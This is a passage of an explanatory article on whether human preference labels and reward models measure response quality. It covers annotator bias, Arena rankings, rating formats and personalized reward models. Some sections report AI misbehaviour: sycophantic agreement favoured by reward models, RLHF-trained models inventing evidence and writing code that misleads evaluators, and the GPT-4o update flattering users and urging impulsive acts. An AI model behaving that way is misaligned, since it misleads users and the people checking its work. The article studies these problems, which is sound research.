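In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively or cautiously. They then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks of a sample. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive responses. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer in the cautious responses, apparently because these were shorter and made fewer claims.

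The researchers admit that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased. They also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a response sounded and how highly people rated it, but this is harder to interpret because good answers may sound more confident.

Expert annotators can also prefer the worse answer. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had crowdworkers and experts compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found a similar bias in language models acting as judges. The judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and their preferences didn't correlate with separate measures of a model's knowledge.

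People may also miss errors because they don't read to the end. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators tend to skip the later part of a response, especially one they go on to reject. They were more likely to reread the response they chose. An annotator could therefore miss a mistake in the last paragraph that they would have objected to in the first.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

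Some wrong answers are attractive because they agree with the user, which is called sycophancy. For each of the 266 misconceptions in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, five annotators compared a response that agreed with the user to one that explained why the user was wrong. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder, meaning that the language model Claude 2 gave it a higher probability of being true.

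The researchers deliberately made the test difficult by generating 4,096 candidates for each agreeable response and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Annotators therefore compared a correction with an unusually persuasive falsehood. However, the annotators weren't the users who had stated the belief, so the experiment leaves out any pleasure people take in being told they were right.

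The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored the agreeable response above a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable response scored higher 45 percent of the time. The 95 percent figure may therefore reflect a preference for fuller answers as well as for agreement.

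In another test, the researchers told a language model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 responses to each misconception and kept the one with the highest score. For the hardest misconceptions, that response was still sycophantic about 75 percent of the time. About 25 percent of the time, none of the responses was truthful. When at least one was, a sycophantic response still scored highest about two-thirds of the time.

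The reward model did better when the researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. They hadn't retrained it, so how closely its rankings matched the truth could depend on what the user appeared to want.

Ordinary preference data show a weaker effect. "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data for 23 features, then predicted from those features which response annotators had chosen. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen.

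*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate because the user was right. Counting how often annotators choose the more agreeable response therefore overstates how often they choose the worse one.

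### A disputed experiment on training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training could make wrong answers more convincing. A language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, which gave them a reason to look for the correct answer and not just report which argument they liked.

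In a second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The researchers compared the models before and after RLHF on questions that both versions got wrong:

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | A high score from a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
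| Story questions | A high score from a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Across all questions, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after the models were trained, although the models were barely more accurate. On the story questions, the trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently. On the programming task, the trained model wrote programs that were harder to read but often passed the evaluators' own tests.

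Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that Wen and colleagues had cut the stories used in training so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story. The language model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so training could reward only arguments that sounded good.

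Chandna and colleagues repeated the first of the three experiments with the full stories, a newer language model and a prompt that let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they used the shortened stories with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. A score fitted to general preferences therefore helped a model become much more accurate, once both models had the information they needed.

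Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, which don't depend on the training being realistic. Those evaluations still show that people can accept most of a model's wrong answers, even when they have the source text and a financial reason to be right. But the evaluations are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces wrong answers that people accept. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and say that training on users' feedback has already had this effect in real products.

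### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

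OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call."

OpenAI's own account gives no figures. The company had also made several changes at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. A thumbs-up applies to a single response, so it isn't a Bradley–Terry comparison, though the company's tests with users can also include side-by-side choices. The case is still useful because users' approval conflicted with the company's judgment.

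No answer key shows how supportive a chatbot should be, so what made the update worse depends on the standard used. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If so, it had measured the wrong preference. OpenAI later added that its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the update also failed the company's own standard. On the quality reading, a chatbot that talks someone into a reckless decision has given bad advice even if the person remains grateful for it.

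### Length and formatting in Arena rankings

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website that ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes. In 2024 its organizers, a group called LMSYS, added measures of style to the formula:

P(A wins) = σ( strength of A − strength of B + γ × length difference + similar terms for formatting )

The length difference is based on (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), so 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. γ measures how strongly length affects votes. Once the formula includes γ, each model's strength estimates how often it would win if the responses had the same length and formatting.

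LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. If two models are otherwise equal, one unit on the scaled length measure changes an even contest into one that the longer answer wins 56 percent of the time. That modest advantage was enough to move some models a long way:

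| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The ranking in the last column controls for style but still depends on votes, so it isn't a ranking by quality. For example, it doesn't correct for a confident falsehood of average length. LMSYS also warns that length may go together with quality, as when a response to a reasoning question explains each step. The control would then remove some of the credit for a good explanation.

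According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in one type of comparison favored the response on the left, and in May 2026 Arena added a term to the formula to remove the effect. This correction makes sense whether the score measures preference or quality, because nobody thinks a response is better for being on the left. Length is a harder case because people may have good reasons to want a longer answer. If the score is meant to measure what voters prefer, correcting for length makes it less accurate.

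The two readings also lead to different conclusions about a dispute from April 2025 over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Arena had tested an experimental version, which it later described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the public version to the site. On the preference reading, the experimental model was good at exactly what the leaderboard measured, and the problem was that people might confuse it with the public version. On the quality reading, its rank could have been misleading even if Meta had disclosed everything.

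### Checking two million claims

In July 2026, Arena began measuring accuracy directly. AI systems extracted factual claims from about 170,000 comparisons, searched the web and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In ordinary text conversations, 87 percent of the claims were true. These responses averaged about five claims, and if errors were independent, about half of the responses with five claims would include at least one false claim. Voters are therefore often choosing between two partly wrong answers.

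Arena compares the average accuracy of the claims in the two responses and treats the result as another kind of vote. Models' scores based on votes alone had only a weak positive correlation with their scores based on accuracy alone, and Arena described the two signals as "largely orthogonal." Most of the models that voters liked best scored lower as accuracy was given more weight. Some decline is expected, though, because the models at the top of one ranking will usually be lower on another that is only weakly related to it.

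These figures compare whole models and don't show how often voters picked the less accurate of two responses. The accuracy measure also differs from everyday correctness. It averages over claims, so a mistake in the main answer counts no more than one in a side remark. A response that makes no claims, even if it is useless, never loses to one whose claims are true.

Arena's optional factuality ranking gives accuracy a weight of only 25 percent. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that most people would choose a very helpful response that is 90 percent true over an entirely true one that says very little, unless the stakes were extremely high. The weight reflects Arena's own judgment about how much accuracy should count, and could not have been derived from the votes or the fact-checks.

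### When a liking for style is a response to quality

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still often rank wrong answers above correct ones. Suppose annotators choose the wrong answer in 30 out of 100 pairs, for reasons that a reward model can learn, such as a confident tone or agreement with the user. A model that predicts every choice will rank the correct answer first in only 70 pairs. Testing it on new choices by the same annotators won't reveal the problem, which is one reason some benchmarks score reward models on correctness instead.

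We shouldn't assume the same error rate for tasks without an answer key. The evaluators of the story questions had three minutes to search a long text, and the annotators who judged misconceptions couldn't look anything up. Someone comparing two short poems has everything in front of them. They may still judge poetry poorly, but an experiment in which people lacked time or information is little evidence of that.

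A preference for a certain style isn't always a mistake, even where the facts can be checked. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, people rated responses in more complex language higher, and those responses contained fewer factual errors by the researchers' count. In the programming task, evaluators could find mistakes more easily in clearly organized code. Readability makes code better, and a programmer who prefers readable code is also less likely to accept a program that doesn't work.

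Style can also decide a choice between equally accurate answers. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants rated comments on ableist language sentence by sentence and found a human's and an AI system's about equally accurate. Overall, 43.9 percent preferred the AI system's comments and 23.4 percent preferred the human's. The researchers suggest that the AI system's comments may have seemed more coherent or easier to interpret.

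The annotators who liked the friendly answer to the shirt question weren't wrong to value friendliness, but a response could be both friendly and correct. Developers who want to know how much annotators value tone could ask them to compare such a response with a bare "$100".

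## Do ratings of separate attributes come closer to quality than comparisons do?

Annotators who compare two answers to the shirt question have to weigh correctness against friendliness, and the label records only which answer they chose. Developers can instead ask them to rate each attribute separately. These ratings seem to come closer to measuring quality, because each has a stated criterion and an annotator can give both answers a low mark. But an annotator can still rate a wrong answer as correct, and someone has to decide how much each attribute counts.

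### What a rating records

Suppose an annotator rates each attribute of a response from 0 to 4. The friendly answer, $96, might get 0 for correctness and 3 for verbosity, while "$100" gets 4 and 0. If a third response takes another 20 percent off and answers $64, an annotator comparing it with $96 would still pick a winner, but the correctness ratings would show that both are wrong.

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) collected ratings of this kind because existing preference datasets didn't specify what made one response more helpful than another. A model trained on such data could learn to favor long responses just because they were long. If annotators rate verbosity separately, the model may learn to tell length from helpfulness.

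Developers usually train on ratings by regression, which minimizes

(predicted rating − actual rating)²

If annotators rated a response 3 and the model predicts 2.2, the loss is 0.64. Adding 5 to every prediction would greatly increase the loss, so these scores have a fixed zero, unlike Bradley–Terry scores. A developer can also compare them across prompts, as long as annotators used the scale the same way for each prompt.

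Ratings can also involve comparison. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate both responses to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better response would get a much higher rating. A response's rating could therefore depend partly on the response it was paired with.

### The same responses, rated and compared

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) test the two formats most directly, in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators first rated two responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then picked one of seven options: that the first or the second response was slightly better, better or much better, or that neither was valid. The researchers didn't allow ties because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences.

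Three to five annotators judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three most similar labels and rounded the result, then dropped pairs where those three labels were far apart. They also excluded from training the pairs that averaged out to no preference, which left 7,118 pairs. Kappa, again weighted by the size of disagreements, was 0.49 for the raw labels and 0.88 for the final ones.

The two formats mostly agreed. The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, and a difference of 3 or 4 points accompanied 93.4 percent of the strongest preferences. But the same people gave both kinds of label in one sitting, so they had a reason to be consistent.

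When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed an overall preference in 45.5 percent of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons capture finer differences than a five-point scale. This is plausible, since two responses can both deserve a 3 without being equally good. But the procedure could also produce a preference where there was none. If annotators chose at random between the two "slightly better" options, three of them would all agree a quarter of the time. With five annotators, at least three would always agree, and the researchers kept the three most similar labels.

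Under the guidelines, annotators were also supposed to favor the shorter of two responses they considered otherwise tied. Some preferences between equally helpful responses may therefore reflect that rule.

"Preference" is a misleading name for these labels. The guidelines required annotators to put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to search the internet when unsure of a fact. If only one answer was correct, annotators were supposed to call the correct one "much better." An annotator who liked the $96 answer but knew it was wrong would have had to choose the $100 answer. The comparisons are therefore closer to judgments by the designers' standard, which included correctness on factual questions, than to a record of what annotators liked.

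The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from the same language model. They tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the response designated as better first.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
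| Regression on helpfulness, then ordinary Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

Scaled Bradley–Terry training uses the strength of each preference:

Loss = −m × log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so one "much better" label counts as much as three "slightly better" labels. This can change which response wins. Suppose 69 annotators call the $96 answer slightly better and 31 call "$100" much better. If developers trained on these labels individually, the weighted votes would be 69 for $96 and 93 for "$100", and "$100" would score about 0.30 higher.

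The best regression model and the best model trained only on comparisons were 0.3 points apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format doesn't matter very much. Their annotators applied similar criteria in both formats, so the result doesn't show that ratings of correctness would match comparisons based on what people like.

Combining the formats gave the best result, and the score rose to 94.1 when the researchers moved the model's parameters further in the direction of the second stage's changes. They attribute the gain from combining the formats to complementary information in the two kinds of label. However, adding ordinary Bradley–Terry training to the regression model did not improve it, so the gain depended on how the second stage used the strength of preferences.

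*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) also presents a model that returns both an overall preference score and separate attribute scores. Its theoretical argument assumes that responses with higher preference scores tend to have higher attribute scores overall. That assumption is reasonable for most data, but it means the argument can't be used as evidence that preference and quality are correlated.

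### When choices and ratings disagree

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between two bets and to put a price on each. One bet offered a high chance of a small prize, and the other a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who set a price start from the size of the prize and don't adjust enough for the odds.

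Such *preference reversals* are awkward for the preference reading, because the same person seems to prefer each bet to the other, depending on the question. A developer who wants to measure preferences has to decide which question reveals them. On the quality reading, unless the items are equally good, at least one of the two orderings must be wrong, but the reversal doesn't show which.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) looked for a similar effect with chatbot responses. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons for the same 500 pairs, allowing ties in both. The results matched for only 40.6 percent of pairs. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, but in 14.2 percent of pairs, the response with the higher rating lost the comparison. That is about a third of the pairs that had a winner in both formats.

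Some of this is ordinary inconsistency. In the comparisons, a fourth annotator agreed with the verdict of the first three only 62.7 percent of the time, even when a tie called by just one side counted as half an agreement. The pairs with inconsistent verdicts also tended to be closer in quality. Bansal and colleagues suggest that raters favor dense responses while people making comparisons favor accurate ones. But in one of their examples, people making comparisons chose a response because it was dense, and raters marked it down for the same reason.

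Their experiment on training is better evidence that the format matters. They trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, both from an AI labeler, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the model trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the improvements were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A developer who tested only with comparisons would have thought that comparisons were much better training data.

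### How much better is it?

Another problem with comparisons is that they are *ordinal*, meaning that they show which response is better but not by how much. *Cardinal* data show both. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method that uses only ordinal comparisons can always find the most preferred language model among those a developer could build.

Suppose a developer can build either of two models. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B improves the style of the answers to two others. If the developer values the correction at 100 and each style improvement at 0.2, they should choose A, although B wins on two of the three prompts. Another developer who cared only slightly about the medical error would give the same three labels but should choose B. A method that uses only the labels must recommend the same model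 to both developers, so it will be wrong for one of them. The comparisons don't show how much each prompt matters to one person, just as they didn't show how much a choice mattered to different people in the Pell Grant example.

The distance between two Bradley–Terry scores doesn't measure how much better one response is, because it depends only on how often people choose each response. A response with an obvious spelling mistake corrected and one with a dangerous medical error corrected would both beat their originals in nearly every comparison, so the two improvements would get similar score differences.

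Ordinary ratings don't solve this problem. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a 5 on a five-point scale isn't five times as good as a 1, because the numbers don't measure amounts. The same objection applies to scaled Bradley–Terry training, where the researchers chose to count "much better" three times as much as "slightly better".

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected more than 25,000 answers. In one case, the worse response to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error, "#NAME?", and the improvement was valued at 6.34. In another, both responses explained the term "nuclear family", and the improvement was valued at only 0.13. Annotators reported that naming a price took about 6 to 10 percent longer than making a comparison.

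Models trained on the prices predicted new prices with 56 percent less squared error than models trained on comparisons. This suggests that annotators weren't naming prices at random, though a model trained on prices would be expected to predict them better. The trained language models also did better on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. But the annotators didn't pay anything, and their prices may not accurately reflect even what they wanted.

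Cardinal data don't necessarily measure quality. Whitfill and Slocum say they mean the developer's preference, and a person can strongly prefer a wrong answer. An annotator who wrongly thinks that the shirt cost $96 might pay a lot to replace "$100" with "$96".

### Allowing annotators to reject both responses

Annotators can also say that both responses are bad without rating either one. *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave them this option but left those labels out of training. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train on them. They adapt McFadden's model of economic choice and treat rejecting everything as another option, with a score of 0. The probability of choosing A is then

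P(A chosen) = e^(r_A) / (1 + e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

where the 1 stands for rejection, since e^0 = 1. If A scores 1 and B scores −1, annotators choose A 67 percent of the time, B 9 percent, and neither 24 percent. If both scores fall by 3, annotators reject both responses 87 percent of the time. In an ordinary comparison, A would beat B 88 percent of the time in both cases, so the labels couldn't reveal the difference.

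This matters when a chatbot generates many responses and shows the user the one with the highest score. On hard prompts, that response may just be the least bad. In Rho and Lee's experiments with a movie-review sentiment task, this happened more than twice as often with 32 candidates as with one. Their method stops when it finds an acceptable response and can decline to answer if it finds none. It reduced such failures by 70 percent.

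The new zero is the threshold at which annotators find an answer acceptable. Rho and Lee assume that this threshold varies from prompt to prompt, because people tolerate more imperfection in a creative answer than in a factual one. A positive score therefore means "good enough for this request, according to these annotators". If most annotators overlook the discount mistake, the $96 answer will score above zero.

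### Do the ratings measure what their names say?

Annotators may use a scale differently even when they agree on which response is better. A strict annotator might rate two responses 1 and 2, while a generous one rates them 3 and 4. Both would choose the second response, so comparisons remove this difference, while regression on the ratings treats it as disagreement.

Comparisons with degrees of strength reintroduce some of the problem. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same seven options with annotators from two companies. One company's annotators most often called a response "better", while the other company's averaged labels clustered around no preference. The researchers suspect that the first company had trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, though the prompts also differed.

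Clearer guidelines can make ratings more consistent. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues raised agreement on correctness from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.79 by clarifying difficult cases, reviewing the ratings, and filtering out annotators and responses with low agreement. They excluded about half of the ratings they had collected. Like any filtering by agreement, this could have removed people who were right when most were wrong.

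Ratings of separate attributes may also be affected by the *halo effect*, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes a standard definition, the influence of a "global evaluation" on judgments of individual attributes. An annotator who likes the friendly answer might rate it higher for correctness without checking the price. The correctness rating would then be another measure of how much the annotator liked the response.

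In HelpSteer2, ratings of correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94. That could be a halo effect, but careful ratings would also be correlated, because a wrong answer is usually unhelpful. Wang and colleagues favor a similar explanation, arguing that nearly all the responses were coherent, so the helpful ones differed from the rest mainly in accuracy. Annotators could clearly tell some attributes apart, since the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was only 0.06.

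*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tries to separate the halo effect from real connections between attributes. It measures how strongly scores for different traits of student essays correlate after a statistical model accounts for differences between essays and raters. Some correlation remained for both human and AI raters, and it was usually stronger for humans. On one set of essays, it was 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters, with a median of 0.19 for AI judges. On another, it was 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans and 0.37 for the AI judges. One precaution against the halo effect is to judge each criterion separately, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main experiments.

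Training a reward model on ratings adds another step at which a score can diverge from the attribute it is named after. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained ArmoRM, which gives each response 19 named scores. The ratings came from eight datasets, and the raters included people and GPT-4. Two of the scores are called "helpfulness", and the researchers kept them separate because different judges rated them by different rules.

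An informal audit tested ArmoRM on pairs of HelpSteer2 responses whose human ratings differed by at least 2 points on one attribute and at most 1 point on the others. ArmoRM's score for that attribute ranked the two responses in the same order as the human ratings 95 percent of the time for verbosity, 67 percent for helpfulness and 65 percent for correctness. Guessing would give 50 percent. The audit also reported on scores such as "engagement", which isn't on ArmoRM's published list, so its results for other attributes are hard to interpret.

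These pairs are a severe test for helpfulness and correctness. The two ratings nearly always move together, so pairs that differ much in only one are unusual, and some may reflect annotator mistakes. Still, it makes sense that a model would learn verbosity more easily, because measuring a response's length doesn't require determining whether the response is true.

### Who decides how much each attribute counts?

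To rank responses, a developer has to turn several scores into one. ArmoRM uses a weighted sum:

overall score = w1(x) × r1 + w2(x) × r2 + … + w19(x) × r19

The weights are never negative, add up to 1 and depend on the prompt x, so safety can count for more when a request is dangerous and less when it is about mathematics. Most of the scores tended to rise with length, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each one before adding them up.

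ArmoRM learns the weights from pairwise choices, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose a simpler model has only two scores, both perfectly accurate, with weights that sum to 1. The wrong answer, $96, gets 0 for correctness and 1 for friendliness, and the correct answer, $100, gets 1 and 0.4. The correct answer wins only if correctness has a weight above 0.375. To match the 69 annotators out of 100 who chose $96, the model would have to give correctness less weight than that. It would then rank $96 first, despite having given it 0 for correctness.

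The weights on separate attributes sometimes hardly matter, but they do when the attributes conflict. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) trains a language model with separate parts for helpfulness and honesty. The two parts complemented each other on a request to scan files for credit card numbers, where one gave a clearer script and the other avoided exposing the numbers. They conflicted on a question about what Real Madrid's president thought of Ronaldo's contract. The helpful part speculated about Ronaldo's future, and the honest part kept to the source. Accurate ratings of both answers wouldn't settle how much speculation a reader should get.

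Rubrics divide the judgment further. *RLBFF* (2025) turns people's written feedback into yes-or-no principles, such as whether the information is accurate or the code is readable. It trains a reward model to judge whether a response satisfies a given principle, and users can choose which principles to apply. For an objective principle, such as whether a price is correct, the result can reasonably be read as a measure of quality. But someone has to choose the principles and, if there are several, decide how to weight them.

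Experts can get the weights wrong even by their own standards. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined rubrics that experts had written for professional and computing tasks. In 10 of 48 rubrics, criteria that a language model playing a panel of five experts considered less essential tended to carry more weight. The model's judgments aren't decisive, but badly chosen weights can put a wrong answer ahead of a correct one. Suppose a rubric for the shirt question gives 2 points for the correct price, 3 for explaining the steps, 3 for a warm tone and 2 for full sentences. The $96 answer gets 8 out of 10 and "$100" gets 2.

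Aich and colleagues propose checking how high a response could score after failing one essential criterion. Here it could score 8 out of 10, so the check would reveal the problem before training. The developer could then give points only to responses with the correct price. With comparisons, the developer would have to persuade the annotators to weigh correctness differently and collect the labels again.

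## Does fitting a reward model to each person settle the question?

Developers can fit a score to each person instead of finding one set of weights for everybody. Someone who likes a friendly tone and someone who only wants the right price then get different rankings of the same two answers about the shirt. These differences seem to reflect preference, because the price of the shirt doesn't depend on who asks, but they can also reflect how reliably each person judges. Some responses are also better for one person than for another, whatever either of them prefers.

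### A score for each person

If h stands for a person, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(h chooses A over B, given x) = σ( r_h(x, A) − r_h(x, B) )

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues point out in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) that a user often supplies only 5 to 15 comparisons. That is far too few to train a reward model from scratch, so developers share most of the model across users and learn only a little about each person.

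Some methods learn an *embedding* for each person, a list of numbers that the model receives along with the prompt. Variational preference learning (2024) infers the embedding from a few of a person's labeled comparisons, so it also works for people who weren't in the training data. Other methods assume that people fall into types. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes procedures that estimate people's types and fit a language model to each type at the same time. PAL (2024) treats each person as a blend of a few typical patterns of preference.

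*LoRe* (2025) learns a few shared reward functions and combines them using a short list of weights for each person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also learns starting weights that can be adjusted to a new user with little feedback. *SynthesizeMe* describes each user in words instead of numbers. It uses a language model to generate possible reasons for some of a user's choices, keeps those that help predict the user's other choices, and turns them into a short description for the reward model.

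Developers don't have to use predictions about a person to serve that person. Jury learning, a 2022 method for tasks such as flagging toxic comments, predicts how each annotator would label an item. The developer chooses which annotators count as jurors, and their predicted labels are combined into a verdict. Coyne thinks developers may have reason to weight annotators by group when a minority judges very differently from the majority, but probably not if the annotators' job is only to extend the designers' judgment. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, suggest fitting a reward model to each type of user and averaging the scores to train one chatbot for everybody.

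### Learning a person's weights from 30 choices

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe a method of the shared-functions kind in detail. The score is

r_h(x, y) = w_h1 × φ1(x, y) + … + w_hd × φd(x, y)

where each φ is a feature of the response and each w is the weight that person h gives it.

The developers collect comparisons labeled with an ID for each annotator. They build a reward model that returns d numbers (the features) instead of one, and train the features and each annotator's weights on them together, using the Bradley–Terry loss. They don't specify what the features should be. For a new user, they freeze the features, ask the user for about 30 comparisons, and fit only the user's weights. This step is ordinary logistic regression, which predicts the user's choice from the differences between the two responses'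 features.

Suppose there are two features that happen to correspond to correctness and friendliness. The $96 answer has a value of 0 for correctness and 1 for friendliness, and the $100 answer has the reverse. Maya's past choices give her a weight of 0.5 on correctness and 2 on friendliness. Her scores are therefore 2 for the $96 answer and 0.5 for the $100 answer, and the model predicts that she picks the $96 answer about 82 percent of the time. Tom's weights are 2 and 0.5, so the model predicts that he picks it about 18 percent of the time. Real features have no names, so a developer would have to work out what they represent.

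*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) asks each new user questions chosen to reveal that user's weights quickly. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for treating the estimated weights as exact, even though a few comparisons leave them uncertain.

Barreto and colleagues tested their method on artificial users, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons from a new user, the method predicted about 70 percent of that user's choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, with the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance. The researchers also fitted personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model, trained without data on who made each choice, but this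 did no better than a single shared score.

The advantage of personal weights was smaller when users had similar tastes. If everyone agrees, the extra weights only give the model more to learn, so it may need more data. The artificial users were also programmed to have tastes and never made mistakes, so the experiment couldn't show what the weights would measure in people who make mistakes.

### The gain over a shared score

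If 51 percent of users prefer one answer and 49 percent the other, a chatbot that gives everyone the more popular answer gives nearly half of them the one they like less. A chatbot that knows who is asking could, in principle, give each user the answer they prefer. Much of the research on how far developers can achieve this in practice uses PRISM, a dataset for which 1,500 people in 75 countries described themselves and what they wanted from AI, then rated responses in their own conversations. Each rating is therefore linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

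The best test with real people comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, who brought back 530 of the participants two years later. Each participant talked with four models without knowing which was which. One had adapted to that person's PRISM ratings through an embedding, and another had trained on everyone's ratings together. The third was the original model, and the fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt. (The researchers used a form of direct preference optimization, so they tested personalized chatbots and not a separate reward model.)

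| Model | First reply chosen as the best | Rating compared with the original model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the person in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three-quarters of the improvement in ratings therefore came from training on other people's preferences as well as the participant's own. Adapting to the person added about 1.5 points out of 100. Both trained models wrote longer replies, which participants tended to like, but the personal model kept some of its advantage over the original model after the researchers accounted for length.

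Ryan and colleagues compared reward models directly on PersonalRewardBench, which they built from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. These are the shares of users' choices that methods using an 8-billion-parameter model predicted correctly:

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| One shared Bradley–Terry model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Shared model plus SynthesizeMe's description and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |
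| Variational preference learning | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |

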